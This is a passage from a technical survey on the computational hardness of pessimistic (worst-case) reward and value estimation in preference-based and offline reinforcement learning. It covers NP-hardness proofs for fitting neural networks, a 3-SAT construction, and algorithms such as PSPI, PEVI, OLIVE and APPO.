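None of these papers proves that finding the worst reward is NP-hard or cites a proof. A proof may exist elsewhere, but Kang and Oh or Wang and Zhou would have had good reason to cite it. Still, "hard in general" is correct in a weak sense. General function approximation allows any reward class, so one class whose minimization is hard is enough to justify the phrase, and such a class is easy to construct.

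### Fitting small networks

Researchers have proved hardness for a related problem, finding the weights that fit the data best. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, from the late 1980s, Blum and Rivest studied a network with $n$ binary inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Each is a threshold unit, which gives one of two outputs depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. They proved that deciding whether any weights correctly classify every example in a list is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP. This holds even if the number of examples grows only in proportion to $n$.

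Blum and Rivest reduce from set splitting, the problem of dividing $n$ items into two groups so that none of some given subsets lies entirely in one group. They make the origin a positive example and the point for each single item a negative one. Each subset also becomes a positive example, at the sum of its items' points. Each hidden unit divides the space with a plane. Six more points in three extra dimensions force the output unit to combine the planes so that together they cut off every negative point from the origin, while neither cuts off a positive point. An item goes in group one if the first plane cuts off its point, and in group two otherwise. If a subset lay entirely in group one, the first plane would cut off all its items' points and therefore their sum, which is a positive example. The same argument applies to group two and the second plane, so the planes give a valid split.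 Conversely, a valid split gives suitable planes.

The hardness depends on the form of the network. If the output unit computes an exclusive-or and inputs can take three values, fitting is still NP-complete. But a single threshold unit that also receives the products of pairs of inputs can classify any data that this network can, and linear programming fits that unit in polynomial time. Someone who only wants a good fit can use that unit instead. In the inner minimization, however, this switch could admit reward functions that the original network cannot represent, which could make the minimum too low.

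According to Goel and colleagues, some papers credit Blum and Rivest with proving that fitting ReLU networks is hard. Goel and colleagues say it is unclear to them how this would follow from a result about threshold units, and they proved hardness separately for networks that output a sum of ReLUs, each multiplied by 1 or −1. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) settled most of the remaining cases.

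| Hidden ReLUs | Input dimension | Finding the best fit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Grows | NP-hard for squared error, but easy if a perfect fit exists | Goel and colleagues |
| Any fixed number above one | Grows | NP-hard even if a perfect fit exists | Goel and colleagues |
| Grows, but fewer than the examples | Two | NP-hard even to decide whether a perfect fit exists | Froese and Hertrich |
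| At least as many as the examples | Any | A perfect fit exists if equal inputs have equal targets | Froese and Hertrich |

In the hard instances with two input dimensions, the number of ReLUs grows, so the result is compatible with *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018), which gives a polynomial-time method for two ReLUs when the input dimension is fixed. Froese and Hertrich build the hard instances from "levees", stripes on which the network's output rises from 0 to 1, stays level and falls back to 0. A levee takes four ReLUs, and the data points allow it to run only in certain directions, so each direction can encode one choice in a version of 3-SAT.

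If fitting is hard even when a perfect fit exists, then guaranteeing an error within any constant factor of the lowest is also hard, because the lowest error in that case is zero and any multiple of zero is zero. Goel and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ of the lowest error when weights and targets are bounded. Its running time is polynomial in the number of examples and the dimension, but exponential in $k^5/\varepsilon^2$ for $k$ ReLUs. With three ReLUs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $k^5/\varepsilon^2$ is 24,300.

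These theorems don't apply directly to preference data. Froese and Hertrich assume numerical targets and a loss that is zero only at an exact match, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss of a single comparison is never zero. Repeated comparisons could serve as a numerical target, because if people choose a response over the reference 75% of the time, the likelihood is highest only when the gap in reward is $\ln 3$. The hardness may therefore extend to preference data, but none of these papers proves that it does. Froese and Hertrich also expect that smooth activation functions would require fundamentally different techniques.

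*NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-hard to find the smallest number of hidden units such a network needs. That problem is part of choosing an architecture, which the developer does before the inner minimization.

### When the best fit is already known

Even a proof that fitting a network to preferences is NP-hard would not show whether the inner minimization is hard, because a developer has already found the maximum-likelihood reward before starting it. That reward belongs to the set of rewards consistent with the data, and the remaining task is to search the set for the one that gives a policy the lowest value.

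Finding the worst reward function can be easy once the best fit is known, even when finding that fit is hard. Suppose a network class is NP-hard to fit and the reference response's reward is fixed at zero. We add one weight between −1 and 1 that sets the reward of a new response and affects nothing else. Finding the best fit is as hard as before, but given that fit, setting the extra weight to −1 immediately gives the worst reward function for the policy "always give the new response".

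Reward models built from language models have far more weights than there are comparisons to fit, so we can infer little about them from the hardness of fitting small networks. Extra width can also make the inner minimization easy. If a network with one hidden layer has at least as many ReLUs as there are distinct responses in the comparisons and the policy's output combined, it can set those responses' rewards independently. The minimization is then convex, but, as before, the comparisons don't constrain the rewards of new responses.

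### A class that is easy to fit but hard to minimize over

The following construction is our own illustration, not a published theorem. It starts from a 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, each containing three different variables. The reward class has $n$ weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, each between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A clause is made of three *literals*, which are variables or their negations. The literal $x_i$ has the value $w_i$, and "not $x_i$" has the value $1-w_i$. Every clause becomes a response that a chatbot could give, with the reward

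$$r_w(\text{clause})=-\max(\text{values of its three literals}).$$

For the clause "$x_1$ or not $x_7$ or $x_{11}$", the reward is $-\max(w_1,\,1-w_7,\,w_{11})$. A small ReLU network can compute it from a description of the clause, because $\max(a,b)=a+\max(0,b-a)$.

The chatbot can also give two other responses, K and L, whose rewards are −0.95 and −1.95 for any choice of weights. People have compared K with L many times but have never compared a clause response with anything.

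Fitting this class is trivial because every setting of the weights predicts that people prefer K to L about 73% of the time, so all settings give the recorded comparisons the same likelihood. Any setting is therefore a best fit, and the version space is the whole box $[0,1]^n$ for any slack. The reference policy is "always K". Subtracting its value adds 0.95 to the value of every policy, so the numbers below don't include this constant.

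The uniform policy gives each clause response with probability $1/m$. Its worst reward is the one that maximizes the sum of the clauses' maxima. Each maximum is convex in $w$ because it is a maximum of linear functions, so their sum is convex too. With all weights but one fixed, the sum is therefore highest at one end of the remaining weight's range. Moving each weight in turn to that end reaches a corner of the box without lowering the sum. At a corner, every weight is 0 or 1, and a clause's maximum is 1 if the corresponding assignment satisfies the clause and 0 if it doesn't.

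The worst value is therefore minus the largest fraction of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. Finding that fraction is the MAX-3-SAT problem. The worst value is −1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the inner minimization is NP-hard for this class, even though a best fit is available from the start.

For example, negating three variables in every possible combination gives eight clauses. Each assignment violates exactly one clause, so the worst value is −0.875. If we remove one clause, the assignment that violated it satisfies the other seven, and the worst value is −1. A computer can check all eight corners for three variables, but 300 variables give about $2\times10^{90}$ corners, which is too many to check.

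Fitting is easy here only because of which comparisons people made. Suppose they had also compared every clause response with K and always preferred K. The likelihood would then be highest when the clause rewards were as low as possible, and those rewards could all reach −1 only if the formula were satisfiable. An oracle that could fit this class to any dataset would therefore solve an NP-hard problem. A developer with such an oracle could give it these invented comparisons and learn whether the uniform policy's worst value is −1. So the construction proves NP-hardness but doesn't prove that a fitting oracle is insufficient.

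### Approximate answers

An approximate worst value might be enough for a developer, and a rough one is easy to get. A random assignment satisfies a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8, so some assignment satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses. The worst value of the uniform policy therefore lies between −1 and −0.875, and guessing the midpoint, −0.9375, is off by at most 0.0625.

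Håstad (2002), in *Some optimal inapproximability results*, proved that unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a meaningful improvement on the random assignment. A later lecture, *Approximation of constraint satisfaction problems* (Håstad, 2008), states the result as a gap. For any $\varepsilon>0$, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction $7/8+\varepsilon$ of the clauses. It is therefore NP-hard to guarantee an error of at most 0.06 in the construction.

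A variant makes the gap much wider by replacing each clause with an equation that requires an even or an odd number of its three variables to be true. Four of the eight assignments to those variables satisfy the equation. Each of the four has a score, which is the sum of the values of the three literals it makes true, minus 2, or zero if that is negative. The reward is minus the largest score. The sum to maximize is again convex, and at a corner the reward is −1 if the equation holds and 0 if it doesn't. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which nearly all the equations can hold at once from systems in which barely more than half can. The worst value is near −1 in the first case and near −0.5 in the second, so even guaranteeing an error of at most 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 0 is NP-hard.

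### Choosing a policy in the same example

The max-min objective is to find a policy whose worst value is as high as possible. In the original construction with clauses, this is no easier than finding the worst value of a given policy. Suppose the formula is either satisfiable or has no assignment that satisfies more than 88.5% of its clauses, which is Håstad's gap with $\varepsilon=0.01$. Suppose also that an algorithm always finds a policy whose worst value is within 0.01 of the best possible. Let $q$ be the probability that this policy gives response K, with the rest of the probability on clause responses. Response L is always worse than K, and allowing it doesn't change the bounds below.

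If the formula is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment gives every clause response a reward of −1. The policy's worst value is then

$$-0.95\,q-(1-q)=-0.95-0.05\,(1-q).$$

The best policy always gives K and has a worst value of −0.95. A policy whose worst value is within 0.01 of this must satisfy $0.05(1-q)\le0.01$, so $q$ must be at least 0.8.

If the formula is not satisfiable, the uniform policy over clauses has a worst value of at least −0.885. The policy that the algorithm finds must therefore have a worst value of at least −0.895. However it divides its probability among the clauses, a random assignment satisfies clauses that carry 7/8 of that probability on average, so some assignment does at least as well. The policy's worst value is thus at most

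$$-0.95\,q-0.875\,(1-q)=-0.875-0.075\,q.$$

This can be −0.895 or higher only if $q$ is below 0.27.

Checking whether $q$ is above one half would therefore reveal whether the formula is satisfiable. So it is NP-hard even to find a policy within 0.01 of the best max-min value. Without the gap, the best assignment for an unsatisfiable formula might violate only one of its $m$ clauses. The argument would then prove hardness only for error tolerances that shrink as $m$ grows.

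The problem is hard because the worst case is a single reward function for the whole policy. Taken alone, each clause response has a worst-case reward of −1, reached by making one of its literals true. A method that penalizes each response separately can therefore compute its penalties easily, and it always chooses K. Choosing K also satisfies FREEHAND's main theorem, which guarantees a policy at least as good as the reference. The theorem gives no guarantee relative to policies that use clause responses, because their coverage coefficient is infinite unless the true reward function is the worst one.

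If the formula is not satisfiable, though, the uniform policy is better than K by at least 0.065 under every reward in the version space, and a developer who settles for K misses this gain. The construction therefore shows that the max-min problem is hard, but not that every policy with a useful guarantee is hard to find.

The result also doesn't establish how often hard instances occur. We built the class to encode formulas, and the comparisons don't constrain the weights at all. Nobody has shown that reward models trained on human preferences contain anything similar. Their comparisons might constrain the worst reward enough to make it easy to find, or other features of the network might make it harder. Even when a problem is NP-hard, many large instances can be quick to solve. For example, existing programs solve many 3-SAT formulas with thousands of variables.

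### Searching over inputs instead of weights

Researchers sometimes confuse the inner minimization with network *verification*, a similar problem. A verifier fixes a trained network's weights and finds how low or high the output can go as the input varies, for example over all images that differ only slightly from a given photograph. The inner minimization instead fixes the responses and their probabilities and varies the weights.

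In this construction, the two problems coincide. The sum of the clauses' maxima is also the output of a ReLU network that takes $w$ as its *input* and whose fixed weights encode the formula. Verifying that this output stays below $m$ for every input in the box is equivalent to proving that the formula is unsatisfiable, so verification is also NP-hard.

For most networks the two problems differ in structure. The output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear in its input. Fixing which units are active leaves a linear program, and an exact verifier can search through the possible combinations of active units. When the weights of several layers vary at once, the output contains products of unknown weights, like $uv$ in the earlier two-weight reward. Fixing the active units doesn't remove these products, so each remaining problem can still be nonconvex.

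The search regions also differ. A verifier often examines a small neighbourhood of one input, while the version space can include very different settings of billions of weights. A tool that verifies large networks over their inputs may therefore be unable to certify a worst reward, and a theorem about the hardness of verification doesn't by itself apply to the inner minimization. Verification is more relevant to the outer search, which looks over inputs for a response that a fixed reward model overrates.

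## The same obstacle in offline reinforcement learning

Two years before FREEHAND, researchers in offline reinforcement learning proposed choosing a policy by its worst case over a version space. Their data contain rewards instead of preferences. Each record lists a state $s$, the action $a$ taken there, the reward $r$ that followed and the next state $s'$. The uncertainty is about how much reward a policy would collect over many steps if it took actions that are rare in the records.

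### Value functions and Bellman error

A *value function* describes long-run earnings. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards, with rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*,

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma\,Q^\pi(s',\pi)\big],$$

where $Q^\pi(s',\pi)$ is the average value of the actions that $\pi$ might choose in $s'$. For any other function $f$, the *Bellman error* is the difference between the two sides. A policy's value is $Q^\pi$ at the starting state $s_0$. If we use $f$ in place of $Q^\pi$, the mistake in that value is exactly the average Bellman error over the states and actions that the policy visits, divided by $1-\gamma$.

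Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a pessimistic method on this fact. For each policy, they keep the members of a function class $\mathcal F$ whose estimated squared Bellman error $\mathcal E$ is small, and take the lowest starting value among them:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{f\in\mathcal F_\pi} f(s_0,\pi),\qquad \mathcal F_\pi=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \mathcal E(f,\pi)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

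If every $\mathcal F_\pi$ contains the true $Q^\pi$, the minimum is a valid lower bound, and the data need to cover only the comparator, as with FREEHAND. The loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ records.

The proof uses a threshold of $\varepsilon=139\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)/n$ when values lie between 0 and 1 and the class contains every $Q^\pi$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. Even if the logarithm is only 20, the threshold excludes no function in the class until there are more than 2,780 records.

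### A minimization inside the membership test

The Bellman error is hard to estimate because random transitions inflate the obvious estimate by an amount that depends on $f$. That estimate is the mean squared gap between $f(s,a)$ and $r+\gamma f(s',\pi)$ over the records.

Suppose an episode starts in a state with one available action, which leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and the episode ends. Without discounting, the start state has value 0.5. Half of the records come from the start state and a quarter from each of the other two.

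| Function | Start | Good | Bad | Squared gap | Part due to chance | Squared Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Wrong values | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

The wrong function has the smaller squared gap because it moves the two outcomes closer together, which makes the transition from the start look less random. To correct for this, Xie and colleagues use a remedy that Jiang and Xie credit to Antos and colleagues (2008). They subtract the smallest gap that any function $f'$ in the class can achieve against the same targets:

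$$\mathcal E(f,\pi)=\mathcal L(f,f)-\min_{f'\in\mathcal F}\mathcal L(f',f),\qquad \mathcal L(f',f)=\frac1n\sum\big(f'(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi)\big)^2.$$

The subtraction removes the part due to chance only if the class contains the best predictor of the targets. Xie and colleagues therefore assume *completeness*, which means that putting any member of the class into the right side of the Bellman equation gives another function in the class, at least approximately.

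This problem has more nested levels than the one for preference data. A developer with preference data fits the reward class once to set the threshold, and can then test any reward function by adding up log-likelihoods. In offline reinforcement learning, testing a single $f$ for a single policy requires fitting another function, $f'$. The minimum over $f'$ is subtracted, which turns it into a maximum, so the full problem is a maximum over policies of a minimum over $f$, under a constraint that contains a maximum over $f'$. If the fit of $f'$ stops early, the estimated Bellman error is too low and the set admits too many functions. The bound remains valid but becomes looser, as with an imperfect fit to preferences.

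The set of consistent functions also changes with the policy. Suppose the start leads to a state with two actions, worth 1 and 0. A function consistent with the policy that takes the better action must give the start a value of 1, and a function consistent with the other policy must give it a value of 0, so no function is consistent with both.

Jiang and Xie also describe a version that keeps a set of environment models, which give the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A model stays in the set if its log-likelihood on the recorded transitions is close to the best. The set is the same for every policy, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the number of candidate policies. This version resembles the reward problem most closely, but a policy's value is no longer linear in the unknown transition probabilities, because the probability of following a two-step path is the product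 of two of them.

| Version space of | Same for every policy? | Testing one member | Policy's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions | Yes | Add up log-likelihoods | Linear in the reward |
| Value functions | No | Fit a second function | Linear in the value function |
| Environment models | Yes | Add up log-likelihoods | Nonlinear in the model |

### Linear value functions

The extra level of minimization is harmless if value functions are linear in known features, $f=\theta^\top\phi$. The search for $f'$ is then ordinary linear regression, which has a closed form. Subtracting one quadratic function of $\theta$ from another could give a nonconvex result, but Xie and colleagues show that here the difference is always convex. Its quadratic part has the matrix

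$$(I-\gamma\Sigma^{\dagger}B)^\top\,\Sigma\,(I-\gamma\Sigma^{\dagger}B),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi(s,a)\phi(s,a)^\top$ over the records, $\Sigma^\dagger$ is its pseudo-inverse, and $B$ is the average of $\phi(s,a)\phi(s',\pi)^\top$. Minimizing $f(s_0,\pi)+\lambda\,\mathcal E(f,\pi)$ for a fixed $\lambda$ is therefore a convex quadratic program.

If $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma-\gamma B$ are invertible, the set $\mathcal F_\pi$ is an ellipsoid around the standard least-squares estimate $\hat\theta_\pi$. The substitution used for linear rewards then gives the worst value directly:

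$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F_\pi} f(s_0,\pi)=\hat\theta_\pi^\top\phi(s_0,\pi)-\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\|x_\pi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},\qquad x_\pi=(I-\gamma\Sigma^{-1}B)^{-\top}\phi(s_0,\pi).$$

With completeness and plenty of data, $x_\pi$ is the discounted sum of the features the policy encounters. The main difference from linear rewards is that each policy has its own ellipsoid, because both $\hat\theta_\pi$ and $B$ depend on $\pi$.

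### PSPI: small steps against the worst value function

The formula evaluates one policy at a time, and there are usually too many policies to evaluate separately. Xie and colleagues therefore also propose an algorithm called PSPI, for pessimistic soft policy iteration. It starts with a policy $\pi_1$ that chooses actions uniformly at random, and repeats two steps:

1. Find the function $f_k$ that minimizes $f(s_0,\pi_k)+\lambda\,\mathcal E(f,\pi_k)$.
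2. Set $\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta f_k(s,a)}$, which makes actions more likely if $f_k$ rates them highly.

After $T$ rounds, the final policy picks one of $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ at random at the start of each episode and keeps to it.

Jiang and Xie explain why the second step is gradual. Ideally, $\pi_k$ would choose the best action according to $f_k$, but the algorithm must fix $\pi_k$ before it can compute $f_k$. The algorithm is therefore like a player whose opponent moves second in every round. In such games, the exponential update guarantees that the player's average result falls short of the best fixed strategy by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

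PSPI is oracle-efficient if the oracle can find the worst value function for a given policy. This is a stronger assumption than being able to fit functions to data. Jiang and Xie write that the oracle is efficient for linear functions but that "its general feasibility is unclear". With neural networks, it requires minimax optimization, which can be hard to tune despite some reported successes.

Jiang and Xie also discuss a deep-learning implementation by Cheng and colleagues (2022), which estimates values with updates in the style of dynamic programming. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *On Sample-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*, cite the implementation as competitive in practice, but Jiang and Xie say these updates break the guarantee. In a task with a fixed number of steps, dynamic programming fits the last step first, freezes the result and works backwards. The worst value function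 may need low values at later states to lower the value at the start, but the method can no longer change those later values when it reaches the start.

### Does replacing the constraint with a penalty cost data?

PSPI penalizes the Bellman error instead of constraining it. Because $\lambda$ is fixed in advance, the penalized and constrained problems can have different solutions, so PSPI needs its own statistical analysis. The first such analysis gave slower rates.

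| Method and analysis | Rate | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Version space, Xie and colleagues | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much |
| PSPI with linear functions, Xie and colleagues | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times |
| PSPI in general, Xie and colleagues | $n^{-1/5}$ | 32 times |
| Penalty or version space with linear functions, Nguyen-Tang and Arora | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |

The general rate is worse than the linear one because each round of PSPI can add another function to the formula for its policy. The logarithm of the number of possible policies may then grow in proportion to $T$, so more rounds improve the optimization but weaken the statistical guarantee. A sum of linear functions is still linear, so this growth is negligible in the linear case.

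The remaining gap, between $n^{-1/3}$ and $n^{-1/2}$, came from the proof. Ignoring constants, the minimizer $f_k$ satisfies

$$f_k(s_0,\pi_k)+\lambda\,\mathcal E(f_k,\pi_k)\ \le\ J(\pi_k)+\lambda\varepsilon,$$

where $J(\pi_k)$ is the policy's true value, because the true value function is also a candidate. So if $f_k$ has a large Bellman error, it must also underestimate the policy by a large amount. Xie and colleagues drop the term $\lambda\mathcal E$ at this point and later bound the Bellman error separately, by about $1/\lambda$. This gives a total loss of about $\sqrt{1/\lambda}+\lambda\varepsilon$, which is at best proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/3}$. If we keep the term, it offsets most of the loss from the Bellman error, since $\sqrt{C\mathcal E}-\lambda\mathcal E$ is never more than $C/4\lambda$, where $C$ measures coverage. The total is then about $C/4\lambda+\lambda\varepsilon$,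 which is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ at the best $\lambda$. Since $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/n$, this gives the rate $n^{-1/2}$.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora's bound has the same two-term form, but they count episodes instead of single records. They prove the same bound for the penalty and the version space when both use PSPI's policy update. If the logarithm of the number of policies grows in proportion to $T$, balancing the two terms gives a rate of only $n^{-1/4}$ for both methods.

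In this analysis, a penalty needs no more data than a constraint, but that doesn't make the penalized problem easier to solve. Nguyen-Tang and Arora call the constrained problem "computationally intractable" in general, but give no proof. They say the penalized problem has tractable approximations, but their guarantee assumes it is solved exactly. They also analyse a third method, which samples a value function from a distribution that favours a small Bellman error and a low starting value. This method has a comparable guarantee and replaces the minimization with sampling, but the sampling may also require approximation for neural networks.

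### Pointwise bonuses

PEVI, or pessimistic value iteration, avoids the search for a worst value function. Jiang and Xie attribute it to Jin and colleagues (2020). Working backwards from the last step, it fits the value of each state and action by regression, subtracts an uncertainty term $b(s,a)$ and then chooses the action with the highest remaining value. For linear functions,

$$b(s,a)=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

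with a small multiple of the identity added to $\Sigma$. Each step is an ordinary regression followed by a matrix formula. There is no minimax problem, and the policy needs no separate search.

However, PEVI needs stronger assumptions. After the subtraction, the estimate is generally no longer linear in the features, so the right side of the Bellman equation has to be linear for *every* function of states and actions, whereas completeness requires this only for members of the class. Jiang and Xie show that this stronger condition holds only in a *linear MDP*, an environment whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features.

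PEVI also needs better data coverage than PSPI. Its guarantee depends on the average of the penalties at the states and actions that the comparator visits, so the data must cover every feature direction that the comparator uses. PSPI's guarantee requires only that the data cover the comparator's average features. Penalizing a chatbot's responses separately rather than jointly makes the same difference. Xie and colleagues report that, when there are few actions, their version-space method also reduces the amount of data needed by a factor equal to the number of features.

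The trade-off matters most when the features aren't known in advance. Suppose the environment is a linear MDP whose unknown features belong to a large class. For each choice of features, the value functions form a linear class, but the union of these classes isn't linear, so PEVI's formula no longer applies. PSPI's guarantee still holds if the oracle is available. A common shortcut for PEVI is to compute $b$ from a neural network's last layer, as AdvPO does for reward models, but Jiang and Xie say this breaks PEVI's guarantee.

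### A hardness proof from online exploration

The strongest computational result in this area concerns optimism. OLIVE is an algorithm for systems that explore an environment as they learn. In each round, it selects the value function $g$ and policy $\pi$ with the highest predicted starting value among the pairs that satisfy the Bellman equation on average on each dataset collected so far. It then runs the policy and adds a constraint if the policy earns less than predicted.

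Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, asked whether three standard subroutines, called oracles, could carry out this selection. One finds the policy with the lowest total cost on a list of examples, one fits value functions by least squares, and one optimizes a linear objective over the value functions under linear constraints. They proved that, unless P equals NP, OLIVE can't run with polynomially many basic operations and calls to these oracles, even when every average is known exactly and the constraints have no slack.

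Dann and colleagues first show that OLIVE's selection problem is NP-hard even in *tabular* environments, where the states are few enough to list and the class contains every possible value function and policy. They then show that all three oracles run in polynomial time in these environments. If a modest number of oracle calls were enough to solve the selection problem, it would take polynomial time, which would contradict the NP-hardness.

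The theorem is only about OLIVE, and Dann and colleagues say it doesn't rule out other tractable methods. They name the joint optimization over policies and values as one source of the difficulty. In the tabular case, once the policy is fixed, OLIVE's constraints are linear in $g$, so a linear program can find either the highest or the lowest starting value in polynomial time. The NP-hardness therefore depends on choosing the policy together with the value function, and it doesn't carry over to the inner minimization of a pessimistic method.

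The theorem also does not settle the outer search. OLIVE searches for a policy and a value function that are both favourable, while a pessimistic method searches for a policy that does well against an unfavourable value function. For linear rewards, switching from the first search to the second turned an NP-hard problem into an easy one. Showing that pessimism is hard in tabular environments would require a separate reduction.

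A 2025 hardness result on *partial $q^\pi$-realizability* is less closely related to the minimization, because it concerns finding a good policy rather than the least favourable function that fits a dataset. It shows that learning a near-optimal policy can be computationally hard even when the value functions of all policies in a chosen set are linear in known features.

### What carries over to preference data

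PSPI's alternation carries over directly. In the chatbot example, the plain and joking policies start with equal probabilities. The worst weights for this mixture are about 0.93 for directness and −0.43 for humour. With these weights, the plain policy scores 0.93 and the joking one 0.50, so an update with $\eta=1$ lowers the probability of joking from 50% to 39%. If the probability of joking falls below 11.5%, the worst weight on humour becomes positive and the next update raises that probability again. With small steps, the average policy approaches the mixture found earlier, whose worst value is 0.83. Each round requires only one inner minimization.

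For a language model, the policy update is also a problem. Computing the new probabilities exactly requires summing a term for every possible response, and the algorithm must store the worst reward function from each round. A hundred rounds with a 7-billion-weight reward model would mean storing 700 billion weights. Developers would instead adjust one language model's weights, but Jiang and Xie say handling a separate class of policies efficiently is still an open problem.

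Some of the difficulties in offline reinforcement learning don't arise with preferences. The likelihood of a comparison involves no unknown next state, so there is no chance component to subtract and no second function to fit. We can therefore infer little from PSPI's minimax problem about how hard the reward problem is. Completeness isn't needed either. According to Jiang and Xie, enlarging a class of value functions can make completeness fail by more. Enlarging a reward class can only help it contain the true reward, although the version space may grow as well. But if people compare long trajectories and the environment's dynamics are unknown, a pessimistic method needs a set of models as well as a set of rewards.

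The linear-programming oracle would be useful for preference data because it can find a pessimistic minimum in a single call. Dann and colleagues use it this way in VALOR, their algorithm for environments whose hidden states change deterministically. VALOR calls the oracle to find the highest value of a state, and the lowest (the pessimistic minimum), among the functions that agree with its stored estimates. If the two nearly match, it doesn't explore that state further.

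The same oracle could bound the inner minimization over rewards, although Dann and colleagues don't consider this case. A developer would first ask the oracle for the reward function that gives the policy its lowest value, with no constraint from the data. If that function's log-likelihood is too low, the tangent to the log-likelihood there gives a linear inequality on the rewards of the compared responses. The developer adds this inequality as a constraint and calls the oracle again. Because the log-likelihood is concave in the rewards, the rejected function violates the inequality, but every member of the version space satisfies it. These cuts therefore can't discard the worst reward in the version space, as cuts in the space of weights could.

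In the first two-weight example, the first four calls return −4, −3.02, −2.79 and −2.74, approaching the true minimum of −2.73 from below. Each is a valid lower bound, so the developer could stop after any call. However, the number of calls might grow quickly with the number of comparisons, and each call requires a global search over the network's weights. Dann and colleagues suggest that standard continuous optimization can solve such problems in practice for nonlinear functions, but descent got stuck even with two weights. For the class built from 3-SAT formulas, even the first call would have to solve MAX-3-SAT.

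## What the practical substitutes compute instead

To run a pessimistic method on neural networks, researchers usually replace the problem with one that ordinary training can handle. Most of these replacements still require minimizing over the reward class, and their guarantees assume that this minimization is solved.

### A penalty in place of the constraint

Zhan and colleagues outline a version of FREEHAND for practical use. It drops the constraint that the reward must lie in the version space and rewards a good fit instead:

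$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal G}\ J(\pi;r)-\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_{\rm ref}}[r(\tau)]-\eta\,\ell(r).$$

The developer chooses the weight $\eta$ in advance. This form suits gradient training because every term is an average or a sum, so one trajectory from the current policy, one from the reference distribution and one recorded comparison are enough to estimate the gradient for the reward network. Training alternates between changing the reward to lower the objective and changing the policy to raise it, and no step requires checking whether the reward is still in the version space. However, FREEHAND's main theorem covers only the constrained version.

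If the reward class is nonconvex, there may be no penalty weight $\eta$ that recovers the constrained solution. In the two-weight example where the compared responses differ in both features, the new response's true worst value is 0.50, but no $\eta$ yields the reward that gives this value. If $\eta$ is below about 0.44, the penalized minimum is at $u=v=-2$, where the value is −4 but the reward fits the data badly. If $\eta$ is above 0.44, the minimizer fits the data almost perfectly and gives a value of at least 0.76.

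For linear rewards, some weight always gives the constrained solution, but that weight differs between policies. If all policies share one weight, the penalty is roughly proportional to the square of $\|x\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, so in the chatbot example the joking policy's penalty would be 26 times the plain policy's instead of 5 times.

A soft penalty can also help the search. In the first two-weight example, where the responses differ only in $f_1$, descent with penalty weight $\eta=0.1$ starts at $u=v=1$ and passes through the badly fitting rewards near $uv=0$. After a small disturbance, it ends at −2.63, close to the true minimum of −2.73. With $\eta=0.5$, it stops at 1.89. Descent crosses the badly fitting region only if $\eta$ is below about 0.12, but in the other example any $\eta$ below 0.44 admits a reward that the data had ruled out, so a developer would have to know the shape of the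 reward class to choose $\eta$ well.

All members of the class built from 3-SAT formulas fit the comparisons equally well, so the penalty is constant and the minimization is as hard as before.

### APPO: a game between policy and reward

Kang and Oh built adversarial preference-based policy optimization, or APPO, as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward responds. With $\mu$ as the policy that generated the data, the method works as follows:

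1. Fit the maximum-likelihood reward $\hat r$, and a model of the environment if its dynamics are unknown.
2. For the current policy $\pi_t$, find the reward that minimizes $J(\pi_t;r)-J(\mu;r)+\lambda\,\mathcal D(r)$.
3. Update the policy towards actions with a high value under that reward, as in PSPI.
4. After $T$ rounds, return an equal mixture of the $T$ policies, also as in PSPI.

The penalty compares the gaps that $r$ and $\hat r$ predict between pairs of trajectories from $\mu$:

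$$\mathcal D(r)=\mathbb E_{\tau_0,\tau_1\sim\mu}\Big|\big[r(\tau_0)-r(\tau_1)\big]-\big[\hat r(\tau_0)-\hat r(\tau_1)\big]\Big|.$$

It needs no human judgements, so APPO can use unlabelled trajectories to estimate it.

Kang and Oh search over value functions to avoid running $\pi_t$ in the environment, which the second step seems to require. Given a policy, a value function $f$ determines a reward through the Bellman equation, where the reward at each step is the value of $f$ at that step minus its expected value at the next. The policy's advantage over $\mu$ is then the average, over recorded states, of $f$ at the policy's action minus $f$ at the recorded action. A single minimization over $f$ therefore gives both the unfavourable reward and the values that the policy update needs.

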